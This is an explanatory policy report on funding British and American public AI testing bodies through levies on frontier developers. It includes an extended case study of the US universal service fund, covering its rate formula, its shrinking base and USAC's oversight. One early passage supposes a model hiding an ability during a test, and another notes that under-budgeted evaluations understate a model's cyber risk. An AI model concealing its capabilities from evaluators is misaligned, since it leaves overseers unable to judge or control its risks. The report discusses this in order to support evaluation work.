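# Levies on AI developers as a way to fund public AI evaluation and safety research

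## What a sector levy is, and how public AI testing is paid for today

A sector levy is a payment that the law requires from firms in one industry and reserves for a public purpose connected with that industry. Governments use such levies to pay for rural telephone service and the treatment of gambling addiction. Britain and the United States each run a public body that evaluates the most capable AI models. These evaluations are structured tests of a model's dangerous abilities (such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), its behaviour and its safeguards. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both depend on appropriations, money that a legislature grants from general revenue, usually a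 year at a time. A levy on frontier developers, the companies that train these models, would move some or all of the cost from taxpayers to the industry.

### Levies, taxes and fees

A sector levy is a charge on a narrow group of payers, with the proceeds earmarked, or committed in advance to one use. Britain's gambling operators, for example, pay a levy that funds research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Revenue from an ordinary tax, such as a tax on company profits, is pooled and may be spent on anything from hospitals to defence. Governments can also earmark broader taxes, as the United States does when it puts its federal fuel tax into a trust fund for roads.

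A user fee is a charge for a particular service, paid only by those who use it, such as the fee for a passport application. A pro rata assessment divides a public body's costs among the firms it oversees in proportion to their size. If a regulator costs $12 million a year and one firm has a quarter of the industry's revenue, that firm owes $3 million. New York has chosen this method for large frontier developers. A firm may then recover the charge from its customers, which is called pass-through. American telephone companies do this openly by listing a universal service charge on monthly bills.

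Governments charge a levy on a base, such as revenue. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, a base of $50 billion brings in $50 million, and if the base halves, so does the public testing body's income from the levy. An assessment instead fixes the budget and adjusts the rate to meet it, so raising the same $50 million from $25 billion takes a rate of 0.2%. This protects the testing body's income when the base shrinks, but the remaining payers get bigger bills and have more reason to avoid the levy or challenge it in court.

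### The case for charging developers, and the case against

Part of the case for a levy is the standard economics of public goods. Suppose a research team could find a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding an ability during a test. The research would cost $10 million, and the method would be worth $4 million to each of five developers and $30 million to everyone else. The research is worth five times what it costs, but no developer will pay for it alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million while its competitors used the result for free. The dollar figures are invented, but the number of developers is about right. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of an OpenAI policy proposal, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier labs. Developers do test their own models, since customers and lawyers expect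 it, but they have little reason to fund shared methods, comparisons between companies, or results that might embarrass whoever paid for them.

That argument shows only that payment has to be compulsory, and income tax would meet that requirement. Justifying a charge on developers requires a different principle, also used to justify pollution charges, that those who create a risk should pay to have it examined. If they don't, the price of their product leaves out a cost that other people bear, and they sell more of it than they would if the price included that cost.

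The main objection to a levy is that the public benefits from testing and so should pay for it, as it does for police and defence. This objection is strong for some of what the testing bodies do. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests money for CAISI to analyse leading Chinese models and track AI progress around the world. That is closer to intelligence work than to supervision, and it is hard to see why American developers in particular should pay for a study of their Chinese competitors. General taxation also brings the spending before elected legislators every year. And developers may pass the cost of a levy on to everyone who uses AI, which weakens the claim that those who create the risk are paying.

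The objection is much weaker for tests of one company's unreleased model, where the company created the need for testing and stands to gain from the results. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption when OpenAI and Microsoft gave money for AI safety research in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If public testing builds that trust, developers sell more. A mixed system, in which taxpayers fund the intelligence work and developers fund the tests of their own models, seems easier to defend than having either group pay for everything.

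A separate concern is the burden on small firms. Khan describes audit and testing requirements as a tollbooth for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier, and notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who pays for compliance. A levy proportional to firm size would burden entrants less than a flat fee or the full price of a private audit.

### What Britain and the United States spend

Of the two, AISI has much more funding. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which agrees its funding each year with the Treasury and Parliament. In its annual report, published in July, DSIT (2026) said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major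 developers.

Ministers decide the funding in blocks. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put AISI's share of the government's June 2025 spending plans at £240 million. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury promised another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It did not say what period the money covers, so the sum can't be converted into an annual budget. The funding is generous by the standards of public research, but it depends on the goodwill of current ministers, and nothing in the arrangement commits their successors.

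In the United States, the congressional negotiators' statement on the fiscal 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI work as a whole and "up to $10,000,000" to CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although the leading American developers are far ahead of any in Britain. NIST's whole AI programme has 93 positions, and its budget submission does not list CAISI's staff separately.

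For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, NIST put CAISI's existing base at $11 million and requested another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from the agency's budget officials, gave the total as $28 million. With the extra money, NIST planned to fill 34 new positions and publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve in 2029 instead of five. It budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 for each new AI research scientist, depending on grade, which is far below what frontier developers pay people with the same skills.

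This increase came while almost everything else in the budget was shrinking. The administration asked for $854 million for NIST, down from $1.85 billion, although much of the difference was one-off projects that Congress had added. Gates and Szakal report that the House's first version of the budget cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $725.4 million. So CAISI can grow only if NIST makes deeper cuts to its other laboratories. In April, a group of House members had urged appropriators in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) to fund NIST's AI work in full.

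More money would not have solved CAISI's worst problems in 2026, however. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A levy can protect a testing body from a legislature that underfunds it, but does much less to protect it from an executive that controls who runs it and what it may publish.

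### What Congress proposed in 2026

Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation permits spending up to some amount, and an appropriation provides the money. The 2026 proposals for CAISI that named a figure were authorisations or draft authorisations, so even under the largest, the centre would still have depended on yearly appropriations.

The most generous proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. It would establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. It would also require large developers to hire independent verification organisations, private auditors that CAISI would license. The House Democrats' commission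 on AI refused to back the draft.

A narrower bill went further. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law at $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew what the centre would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want a higher figure to endanger the bill.

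The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, does include a charge on developers. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to collect fees from large frontier developers, and those that failed to pay would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. But the fees may cover only "the expenses of administering this subsection", which concerns a register that a few clerks could maintain. Each developer files its name, addresses, main owners and contact people, and renews the filing every year. The fees could not pay for model testing or safety research, and the bill appropriates nothing for CAISI. It also doesn't specify how to divide the cost among the payers.

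Still, the bill shows what a federal levy might look like, because it defines who pays. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers found ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power or money, some would no longer meet the definition, and the agency could not include them again without a new act of Congress. This gap is minor for a register, but a levy using the same definition would lose payers.

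### Testing that developers pay for themselves

The FRONTIER Act would leave the main work of checking developers to private firms paid by those developers. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check that it follows its own safety framework. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. To limit conflicts of interest in the annual audit, the bill bars either side from holding a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. Licensed verifiers would have to disclose their sources of funding, and Congress's auditors would report each year on how independent the market is. Developers would still choose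 their examiners, though, and could switch later. Khan argues that because there are so few labs to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

Developers already accept some outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. The safety pact that President Trump asked leading companies to accept in September 2026 is voluntary. He called for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported that as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Some developers also let independent testers examine models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Without a law requiring access, such testers work on terms that the company agreed to and can decline to renew.

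Gifts are the other voluntary route. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK government launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, and by February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million and was backing 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, charities, and public research agencies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set up an AI Safety Fund that year with more than $10 million from its members and philanthropists.

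The largest gift is in credits rather than cash. HM Treasury announced in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Credits cost the donor less than their face value, and the laboratory can spend them only with the donor. They lower the cost of the laboratory's work, but they also make a public laboratory dependent on the products of two of the companies that another part of the same government is supposed to test.

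### Why the bill is rising

Testing a modern AI model means giving it a task and seeing how far it gets. The model works as an agent, trying something, reading the result and trying again, and the tester pays for the computing power each step uses. If the money for a hacking test runs out after 50 steps, a model that would have broken into the target system at step 400 will look harmless.

In a July 2026 research briefing, AISI said that estimates of a model's cyber risk should always be read together with the computing budget behind them, because low-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what a model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." As models become able to work for longer, a public tester's fixed budget buys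 a less complete assessment, and the resulting error is dangerous because it understates the risk.

The effect of a legal testing requirement could then depend on CAISI's budget. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry out the evaluations. Under that design, cutting CAISI's budget would loosen regulation even if nobody had voted to do so.

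A levy seems to address this because its income need not depend on each year's appropriation. How much it could raise from frontier developers depends on the base. Other industries have paid levies and fees long enough to show what can go wrong, and their experience raises three questions: whether the base will shrink while the spending it must cover grows, who controls the money and whether the firms that pay end up steering the body that spends it, and whether the levy will survive in court if a payer sues.

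## The US universal service fund and its shrinking base

Since the 1990s, American telephone companies have paid a levy into the universal service fund, which makes phone and internet service cheaper for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, oversees the fund, and a private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), runs it day to day. The levy's base has shrunk by more than half since 2003 but the fund's spending has not, and the rate on the remaining base will reach 48.3% in January 2027.

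### What the fund pays for and who pays into it

When telephone service was a regulated monopoly, the FCC used profits from lucrative routes to cover the costly ones. In 1996, Congress replaced this hidden subsidy with an open one by adding section 254 to the Communications Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

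The fund now has four programmes, for which USAC authorised $8.45 billion in 2025, according to *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (Casper, 2026). More than half, $4.55 billion, went to the High Cost programme, which supports phone and internet networks in places that are expensive to serve. E-Rate, which discounts internet service for schools and libraries, received $2.38 billion. Lifeline, which lowers bills for poor households, received $924 million, and rural health care providers received $601 million.

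Under Section 254(d), every telecommunications carrier that offers interstate or international service must contribute to the fund. These are now mainly landline and mobile phone companies. The section also lets the FCC charge any "other provider of interstate telecommunications" if the public interest requires it, and the FCC used this power in 2006 to bring in internet telephony. Revenue from calls within a single state doesn't count, and companies that would owe only a trivial amount are exempt.

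The base is calculated from revenue that the companies report themselves. For the last quarter of 2026, 3,191 companies filed revenue forecasts and USAC estimated the figures for another 199, according to USAC's *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026). Each April, companies report their actual revenue for the previous year, and USAC settles the difference. Companies that forecast too much are refunded at the average of the year's two lowest contribution rates, while those that forecast too little pay the shortfall at the average of the two highest, so companies gain nothing by forecasting low.

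### How the FCC sets the rate

As in an assessment, the FCC starts from the budget and resets the rate to meet it, which it does every quarter. This rate, called the contribution factor, is a percentage of the companies' covered revenue. The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) calculates it for July to September 2026 as follows.

1. USAC expected the programmes to need $2,086.29 million and its own administration to cost $65.82 million. Corrections for earlier quarters, in which forecasts had differed from results, took off $148.98 million. That left a requirement of $2.003130 billion.
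2. The companies forecast $7.221914 billion of covered revenue.
3. The FCC subtracts the requirement from the revenue and takes off a further 1% for contributions that USAC will fail to collect: (7.221914 − 2.003130) × 0.99 = $5.166596 billion. This is the adjusted base.
4. It divides the requirement by the adjusted base: 2.003130 ÷ 5.166596 = 0.3877. The FCC rounds up to the next tenth of a per cent, which gives 38.8%.

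In step 3, the FCC subtracts the surcharge that companies collect on phone bills. Companies have to report the surcharge as revenue, so if the FCC left it in, they would pay a levy on the levy.

The 38.8% therefore works like a sales tax, added to a price that doesn't yet include it. On $20 of interstate calls, a company may add up to $7.76 to the bill, which is about 28% of the $27.76 total. People often mix up these two percentages. Reed, in *USF Contribution Factor Set at 37.0% for Q2 2026*, published by the advocacy group Digital Liberty, puts the fund's share at nearly 37 cents of every dollar of interstate revenue. That is true of the price before the surcharge, but the fund's share of the total that customers paid that quarter was about 27 cents per dollar.

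If covered revenue had been 10% lower and the programmes had needed the same money, revenue would have been $6.499723 billion, the adjusted base (6.499723 − 2.003130) × 0.99 = $4.451627 billion, and the factor 45.0%. The 10% fall in revenue would have raised the factor by 16%. Collecting a fixed sum from 90% of the revenue takes a rate about 11% higher. The rest of the increase comes from step 3, where subtracting the same $2 billion from a smaller total shrinks the adjusted base by almost 14%.

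The factor rises faster the further revenue falls. It would be about 54% with revenue down 20%, about 66% with revenue down 30%, and about 126% with revenue down by half, at which point the surcharge would cost more than the phone service.

Some FCC rules written for low rates already fail at rates this high. A company that sells mostly international calls pays only on its interstate revenue, provided that this is less than 12% of the total. This exemption was meant to keep any company from owing more than its entire interstate revenue. But a company with $13 million of interstate revenue and $87 million of international revenue just misses the exemption, and at the third-quarter rate it would owe about $28 million, more than twice its interstate revenue. In its notice, the FCC acknowledges that this can happen and tells affected companies to ask for a waiver.

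### From under 6% to 48.3%

The factor was under 6% in 2000 and stayed below 20% until the end of 2018, according to the trade news site Broadband Breakfast. The Congressional Research Service puts it at 17.9% in the second quarter of 2016 and 37.0% in the second quarter of 2026. The climb has been uneven. USAC's *Contribution Factors*, the official list, shows it falling from 32.6% to 29.0% in the spring of 2023 and rising to 34.5% that autumn.

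The contribution factor set two more records after reaching 38.8% in summer 2026. It rose to 42% for the last quarter of the year (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*), and on 24 November Neenan (2026) reported in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that it would reach 48.3% the following quarter. That 6.3-point increase is larger than any other on USAC's list, which goes back to the start of 2023.

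The revenue and requirement figures for the five quarters before it are below. Those for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 come from FCC notices, the first of which is *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2025 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025). For the first quarter of 2026, the revenue is from tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025) and the requirement is from the FCC's *Proposed First Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025). For the second quarter, the revenue is from Reed and the requirement is from Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor to Hit 37% in Q2* (2026). The requirement for the fourth quarter of 2026 is calculated from USAC's revenue figure and the 42% rate.

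| Quarter | Covered revenue ($ billion) | Requirement ($ billion) | Contribution factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 7.870 | 2.153 | 38.1% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 7.604 | 2.061 | 37.6% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | about 7.55 | 2.02 | 37.0% |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 7.222 | 2.003 | 38.8% |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | 6.910 | about 2.03 | 42% |

### Lower revenue, higher spending or less leftover money?

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the last quarter of 2026, covered revenue fell by 12% and the requirement fell by about 6%, yet the contribution factor rose by almost four points. Falling revenue more than accounts for this rise. If revenue had held at its 2025 level, the smaller requirement would have lowered the factor to about 35%. If the requirement had not changed, the drop in revenue would have raised the factor to about 46%.

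Most of the drop in the requirement came from accounting adjustments, though. FCC notices show that it fell by $150 million between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and larger corrections for earlier quarters account for $117 million of that. The FCC also told USAC to use leftover E-Rate money to reduce what it collected, and raising that amount from $100 million to $125 million accounts for another $25 million. Lower administrative costs account for most of the rest. Before the E-Rate money was applied, the programmes needed almost the same amount in both quarters, $2.210 billion and $2.211 billion.

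The strain on the base grew much faster than the published factor suggests. The factor rose from 38.1% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 38.8% in the third quarter of 2026, but without the corrections and the leftover money it would have risen from about 41% to about 47%.

Billy Jack Gregg, a retired consumer advocate from West Virginia who has tracked the factor since 2003, had predicted 42.3% for the third quarter. His forecast missed only the $125 million that the FCC decided to use after USAC had filed its numbers, and adding that sum back to the requirement gives exactly his figure. Casper reports that, by Gregg's count of such interventions, the FCC cut projected demand in eight of the previous thirteen quarters, by $632.4 million altogether, and raised it in one, by $219.2 million.

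Money is left over because schools and libraries often spend less than USAC has set aside for them. For the school year that began in July 2026, USAC planned to use $600 million of it in four equal quarterly amounts. The extra $125 million all went to the first of those quarters, the third quarter of 2026, according to USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Fund Size Projections for Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026). The amount to collect for E-Rate, before overheads, therefore rose from $541.25 million in the third quarter back to $666.25 million in the fourth. Almost three-quarters of the $725 million came from the 2023 and 2024 funding years, and most earlier years now have almost nothing left. The FCC can smooth the rate this way for a while, but each use reduces the money available for later quarters.

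The jump to 48.3% is harder to explain, but the formula narrows the possibilities. A factor of 48.3% means that the requirement equals about 32% of covered revenue. If the requirement had stayed at $2.03 billion, revenue would have had to fall by 9% in three months, about twice the 4.3% it lost in each of the two previous quarters. Another 4.3% loss would have raised the factor only to about 45%, and the requirement would have had to rise by something like $110 million to account for the rest. Smaller corrections or less leftover money could have produced that rise without bigger programmes, and on the 2026 figures that seems at least as likely.

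### Why the base shrank

Over the longer run, covered revenue fell from about $75 billion in 2003 to $32.3 billion in 2025, according to Gregg in Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%* (2026). The fund's spending rose from about $6 billion in 2010 to between $8 billion and $9 billion in recent years, roughly in line with inflation. The Congressional Research Service also finds that payments were fairly stable from 2016 to 2025 and concludes that the shrinking base was the main cause of the higher rate.

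The fund's base shrank even though the companies did not, because they sold fewer phone calls and more of other services, and the law charges only what it classes as telecommunications. In section 254, a telecommunications carrier is, roughly, a company that carries its customers' messages without altering them. Landline and mobile calls fit that description, but whether internet access does has been disputed for years. The FCC has tried several times to classify broadband providers as carriers, and a court struck down the latest attempt. As a result, the fund still collects its money from voice calls, although it now mostly supports broadband, as Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025) describes.

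The FCC can extend the base as customers move to new services, as it did in 2006. Customers were replacing ordinary phone lines with interconnected internet telephony, which connects to ordinary phone numbers but carries calls over the internet. The FCC used its optional power to charge these services. Vonage, one of the providers, sued, and in 2007 a federal appeals court sided with the FCC because telecommunications was a "component" of the product Vonage sold.

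That reasoning would seem to cover broadband, since carrying data is a component of internet access, as the FCC has said. But the court had deferred to the FCC's reading of an unclear law, under a doctrine the Supreme Court has since abandoned. A court today would decide for itself what section 254(d) means, and none has yet held that the FCC's reading is the best one. Internet telephony was also an easy case because it was plainly a phone service. People have since replaced many of their phone calls with text messages, video calls and group chats, on services that no one has brought into the base.

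A high rate may also make the base shrink faster. A mobile plan sells calls and data together, so its price has to be divided between them. At 38.8%, every dollar that a company can honestly assign to data instead of interstate calls saves its customers up to 38.8 cents. Separating the two kinds of revenue is difficult enough that USAC ran a training session in 2026 called "Telecom vs. Non-Telecom Revenue". USAC had only 23 audits of contributors' revenue in progress at the end of June 2026, when there were more than 3,000 contributors. Customers who see the surcharge on their bills also have some reason to switch to services without one. None of these sources measures how much revenue the fund loses in these ways, and changing habits probably shrink the base far more.

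### Who else could pay

Gregg proposes extending the charge to broadband. He considers this fair and in keeping with at least the spirit of section 254(d), since broadband is now the main way Americans communicate and the main thing the fund pays for. It would also be easy to administer, because many of the companies already file the forms. A larger base would also lower the factor. If covered revenue had been twice as large in the third quarter of 2026, the factor would have been about 16% instead of 38.8%.

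The objection is that households would still pay. In 2024 the FCC's then chair wrote to Senator Ben Ray Luján that charging broadband revenue would raise broadband subscribers' bills. Supporters reply that the lower rate on phone service could offset that increase over time. For a family that buys both from one company, the charge would mostly move from one line of the bill to another. People who have broadband and make few interstate calls would pay more, and those who still depend on a telephone would pay less. Reed warns that widening the fund could push rates higher. A low rate on a wide base does make new spending easier to approve, but spending has been fairly stable for a decade and the rate has doubled anyway.

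Phone companies want Congress to go further and charge the large online companies, known in Washington as edge providers. They argue that they build and maintain the networks, while search engines, video services and social media companies make fortunes from traffic on them and contribute nothing. Online companies reply that they already invest heavily in network infrastructure, that the FCC has no authority over them, and that their revenues may not be stable or predictable enough to fund a public programme. The objection about revenue is weak, because the present base has lost more than half its value. The objection about authority is much stronger, because even under the 2007 reasoning the FCC would have to argue, company by company, over whether telecommunications is a component of a streaming service or an online shop.

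The carriers have their own interest in a wider base. It would secure the High Cost programme's subsidies to network companies, which many carriers receive, and lower the surcharge on their customers' bills.

Two bills in Congress, S. 1651 and H.R. 4032, would settle the question of authority. The U.S. Senate's *Lowering Broadband Costs for Consumers Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Senators Markwayne Mullin, Mark Kelly, Mike Crapo and Kevin Cramer, would give the FCC 18 months to write rules that make broadband and edge providers contribute. An edge provider is any "provider of online content or services", and the bill's examples include cloud computing, search engines, messaging, videoconferencing and digital advertising. The bill exempts companies that both carry less than 3% of the country's broadband data and earn less than $5 billion a year in the United States, and the FCC could also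 exempt any company whose contribution would be trivial. The examples do not include AI services, but the general definition seems to cover a chatbot sold over the internet. A frontier AI developer with $5 billion of US revenue could therefore have to help fund rural broadband before it faces any levy for AI testing.

The bill leaves the FCC to set the rate and to decide whether to charge advertising revenue, subscriptions, traffic or something else, requiring only that contributions be equitable and non-discriminatory. It would also create a subsidy for the expenses of broadband companies in high-cost areas. Some of the new money would pay for that subsidy, so the contribution factor would fall by less than if the bill only widened the base.

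According to *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026), former FCC officials and broadband advocates discussed in the autumn of 2026 whether to charge cloud providers and "hyperscalers", the few companies that run the largest data centres, including companies that build AI. The Congressional Research Service had noted in July that the debate might widen to data-centre operators, whose services depend on broadband networks. These companies are an attractive source of money because their revenue is growing while voice revenue shrinks. However, their link to the fund's purpose is looser than an internet provider's. A data centre that trains models uses a lot of fibre and electricity, but its business has little to do with rural phone service, and Congress could use the same reasoning to charge almost any large firm with an internet connection.

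Some Republicans oppose seeking new payers until the fund itself changes. Hearn (2026), in *Prominent Republicans Continue to Question USF’s Future without Reforms*, reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a former chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wants an overhaul before lawmakers consider new sources of revenue. Westling (2026), in *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World*, calls on Congress to replace a funding model that he considers outdated. A bipartisan working group from both chambers has been trying to write a bill. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, said in June that a draft would be out that summer, but in October Neenan (2026), in *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft*, reported that the group was still working on it. A week later, in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), the Fifth Circuit Court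 of Appeals threw out the rate for the last quarter of 2025 on the ground that the FCC had no authority to create USAC.

Congress could also fund the programmes from general taxation instead of the levy. That would remove the surcharge from phone bills, spread the cost over all taxpayers and put the spending under closer scrutiny. Critics answer that carriers plan long-term investments around the fund because it doesn't depend on the yearly budget. Another option is to use the proceeds from auctioning radio frequencies to mobile companies, but auctions can take years and the amounts they raise vary widely.

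## Who runs the universal service fund

Widening the base would change who pays into the universal service fund but leave its management with USAC, which bills the carriers, checks applications and arranges payments. All but one of the seats on USAC's board belong to representatives of interested groups, including the carriers that pay into the fund and the schools and carriers that receive money from it. Auditors have found fraud and vague goals in the fund's programmes, and in the summer of 2026 the FCC opened a review of whether USAC should keep running the fund.

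### USAC and its board

USAC is a subsidiary of the National Exchange Carrier Association, whose members are local telephone companies. The FCC at first worried that USAC might favour those companies. In 1998 it decided that USAC had represented all sides fairly and made it the permanent administrator, according to the FCC's 2026 notice *Maximizing Efficiencies in Universal Service Administration*.

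The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its *Administration of Universal Service Programs Is Consistent with Selected FCC Requirements* (2024) explains that USAC is not a federal agency and its staff are not federal employees, so some of the rules that bind agencies don't apply to it. The FCC instead oversees USAC through regulations and a memorandum of understanding, which requires USAC to have the same kind of internal controls against fraud as an agency. FCC rules also cap salaries at the top rate for federal executives, $246,400 in 2024. An outside auditor who examined USAC's pay for 2018 found no written compensation policy and some pay above the limits. USAC drew up a plan to fix the problems, and a review for 2020 found no further deficiencies.

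The board has 20 members. One is the chief executive, and each of the others represents a constituency, such as carriers, schools, libraries or consumers. Their peers nominate them, the FCC's chair selects them, and they serve three-year terms without pay. One committee oversees E-Rate, another oversees rural health care, and a third oversees both High Cost and Lifeline. Each committee prepares the administrative budget for its own programmes, and the full board can change that budget only by a two-thirds vote.

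### From a phone bill to a school

When a phone bill includes a universal service surcharge, the carrier has chosen to pass on the cost, but the FCC sets the rate, called the contribution factor. USAC sends the FCC its estimate of programme costs 60 days before each quarter begins and its estimate of carriers' revenue 30 days before. FCC staff then publish the contribution factor, which takes effect unless the FCC changes the estimates within 14 days. USAC bills carriers every month. A carrier that disputes a bill must pay it first or face interest and penalties.

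The dollar goes into an account at the US Treasury. A school takes bids from internet providers and applies to USAC for a discount. FCC rules determine which services qualify and how large the discount is, from 20% to 90% depending mainly on poverty. On a monthly bill of $1,000, a school with a 90% discount pays $100 and the fund pays $900. USAC checks the application against the rules, but it may not make policy or interpret an unclear rule, and has to ask the FCC. USAC can only recommend a payment, which an FCC official must certify before the Treasury releases the money.

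USAC has even less to decide when the money goes to a rural carrier. Under one part of the High Cost programme, the FCC offered carriers fixed sums to build faster broadband, and 368 accepted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs* (2026). Together they will receive about $18.3 billion over 15 years. They must reach half of the promised locations by the end of 2026 and all of them by the end of 2028, and USAC checks whether they meet these deadlines.

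USAC has the most discretion when it judges whether a recipient broke the rules. Recipients can appeal to USAC and then, within 60 days, to the FCC. In 2025 FCC staff issued six orders upholding USAC's audit findings, which the FCC says saved ratepayers more than $9 million. But recipients who win at USAC have no reason to appeal to the FCC, so the FCC is less likely to see decisions that were too generous than ones that were too strict. The FCC is considering whether USAC should publish all its appeal rulings.

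USAC's own operating costs make up about 3% of the fund's outlays and were $266.6 million in 2025. GAO found that these costs rose by 27.5% between 2018 and 2023, and that their share of outlays rose from 2.2% to 3%. USAC attributed the increase to replacing old computer systems and to stricter checks, many of them ordered by the FCC. For the Lifeline program, USAC increased its staff from 33 to 76 and hired a contractor to review applications.

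According to USAC, the Lifeline checks also lowered the programme's spending by keeping ineligible people out. The share of money spent on administration is therefore a poor measure of waste, because spending to stop bad payments raises administrative costs and reduces payouts, both of which increase that share.

### Fraud and failed projects

In January 2026 the FCC's inspector general, who investigates fraud in its programmes, reported that Lifeline had paid about $5 million for nearly 117,000 dead people in California, Texas and Oregon over four and a half years. Bloomberg Government's *FCC’s Carr, Newsom Clash Over California Payouts to Dead People* (2026) adds that between 16,700 and 39,300 of them joined after they had died. Route Fifty's *FCC could tighten federal Lifeline program rules* (2026) reports that about 80% of the dead subscribers were in California and that people enrolled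 more than once accounted for another $5.5 million. California had been using its own eligibility checks instead of the federal ones under an exemption that the FCC revoked in November 2025.

Oregon's regulators dispute the findings. Broadband Breakfast's *Oregon Pushes Back on Lifeline Fraud Findings* (2026) reports that they blame slow reporting of deaths and temporary pandemic rules for keeping some people enrolled longer than usual. Payments averaged about $43 per dead subscriber, less than five months of the standard $9.25 discount, which is consistent with delays in removing people. But delays can't explain the people who enrolled after they died, who make up at least one in seven of the total. The amounts are small compared with the $924 million Lifeline spent in 2025 alone, although the inspector general's figures cover only three states and two kinds of error.

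High Cost's largest failure in recent years involved defaults rather than fraud, and much more money. In 2020 the FCC auctioned rural broadband subsidies through the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, awarding them to the companies that asked for the least. Nearly 200 bidders won $9.2 billion to connect 5.2 million homes and businesses. By January 2025, winners had defaulted on $3.3 billion of that, which left 1.9 million locations without the promised service. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that the FCC had not vetted bidders well enough and that the auction rewarded companies for underestimating their costs. The FCC had also eliminated the losing bidders, so nobody was in line to take over. USAC did not design the auction, and a government department running it under the same rules would probably have had the same defaults.

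GAO's *Selected Programs Did Not Fully Include Identified Practices to Enhance Oversight* (2025) compared five federal programmes and found that only E-Rate had documented procedures for all nine of the anti-fraud practices it looked for. Documented procedures do not show how much money the programme loses, and recovering that money can take a long time. In September 2025, USAC had recovery of up to $16.9 million from 42 E-Rate audits on hold, according to its *E-Rate Semi-Annual Audit Recovery Report* (2025). A whistleblower's E-Rate fraud case against an AT&T subsidiary, over allegations dating back to 2002, was still awaiting trial when Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported on it.

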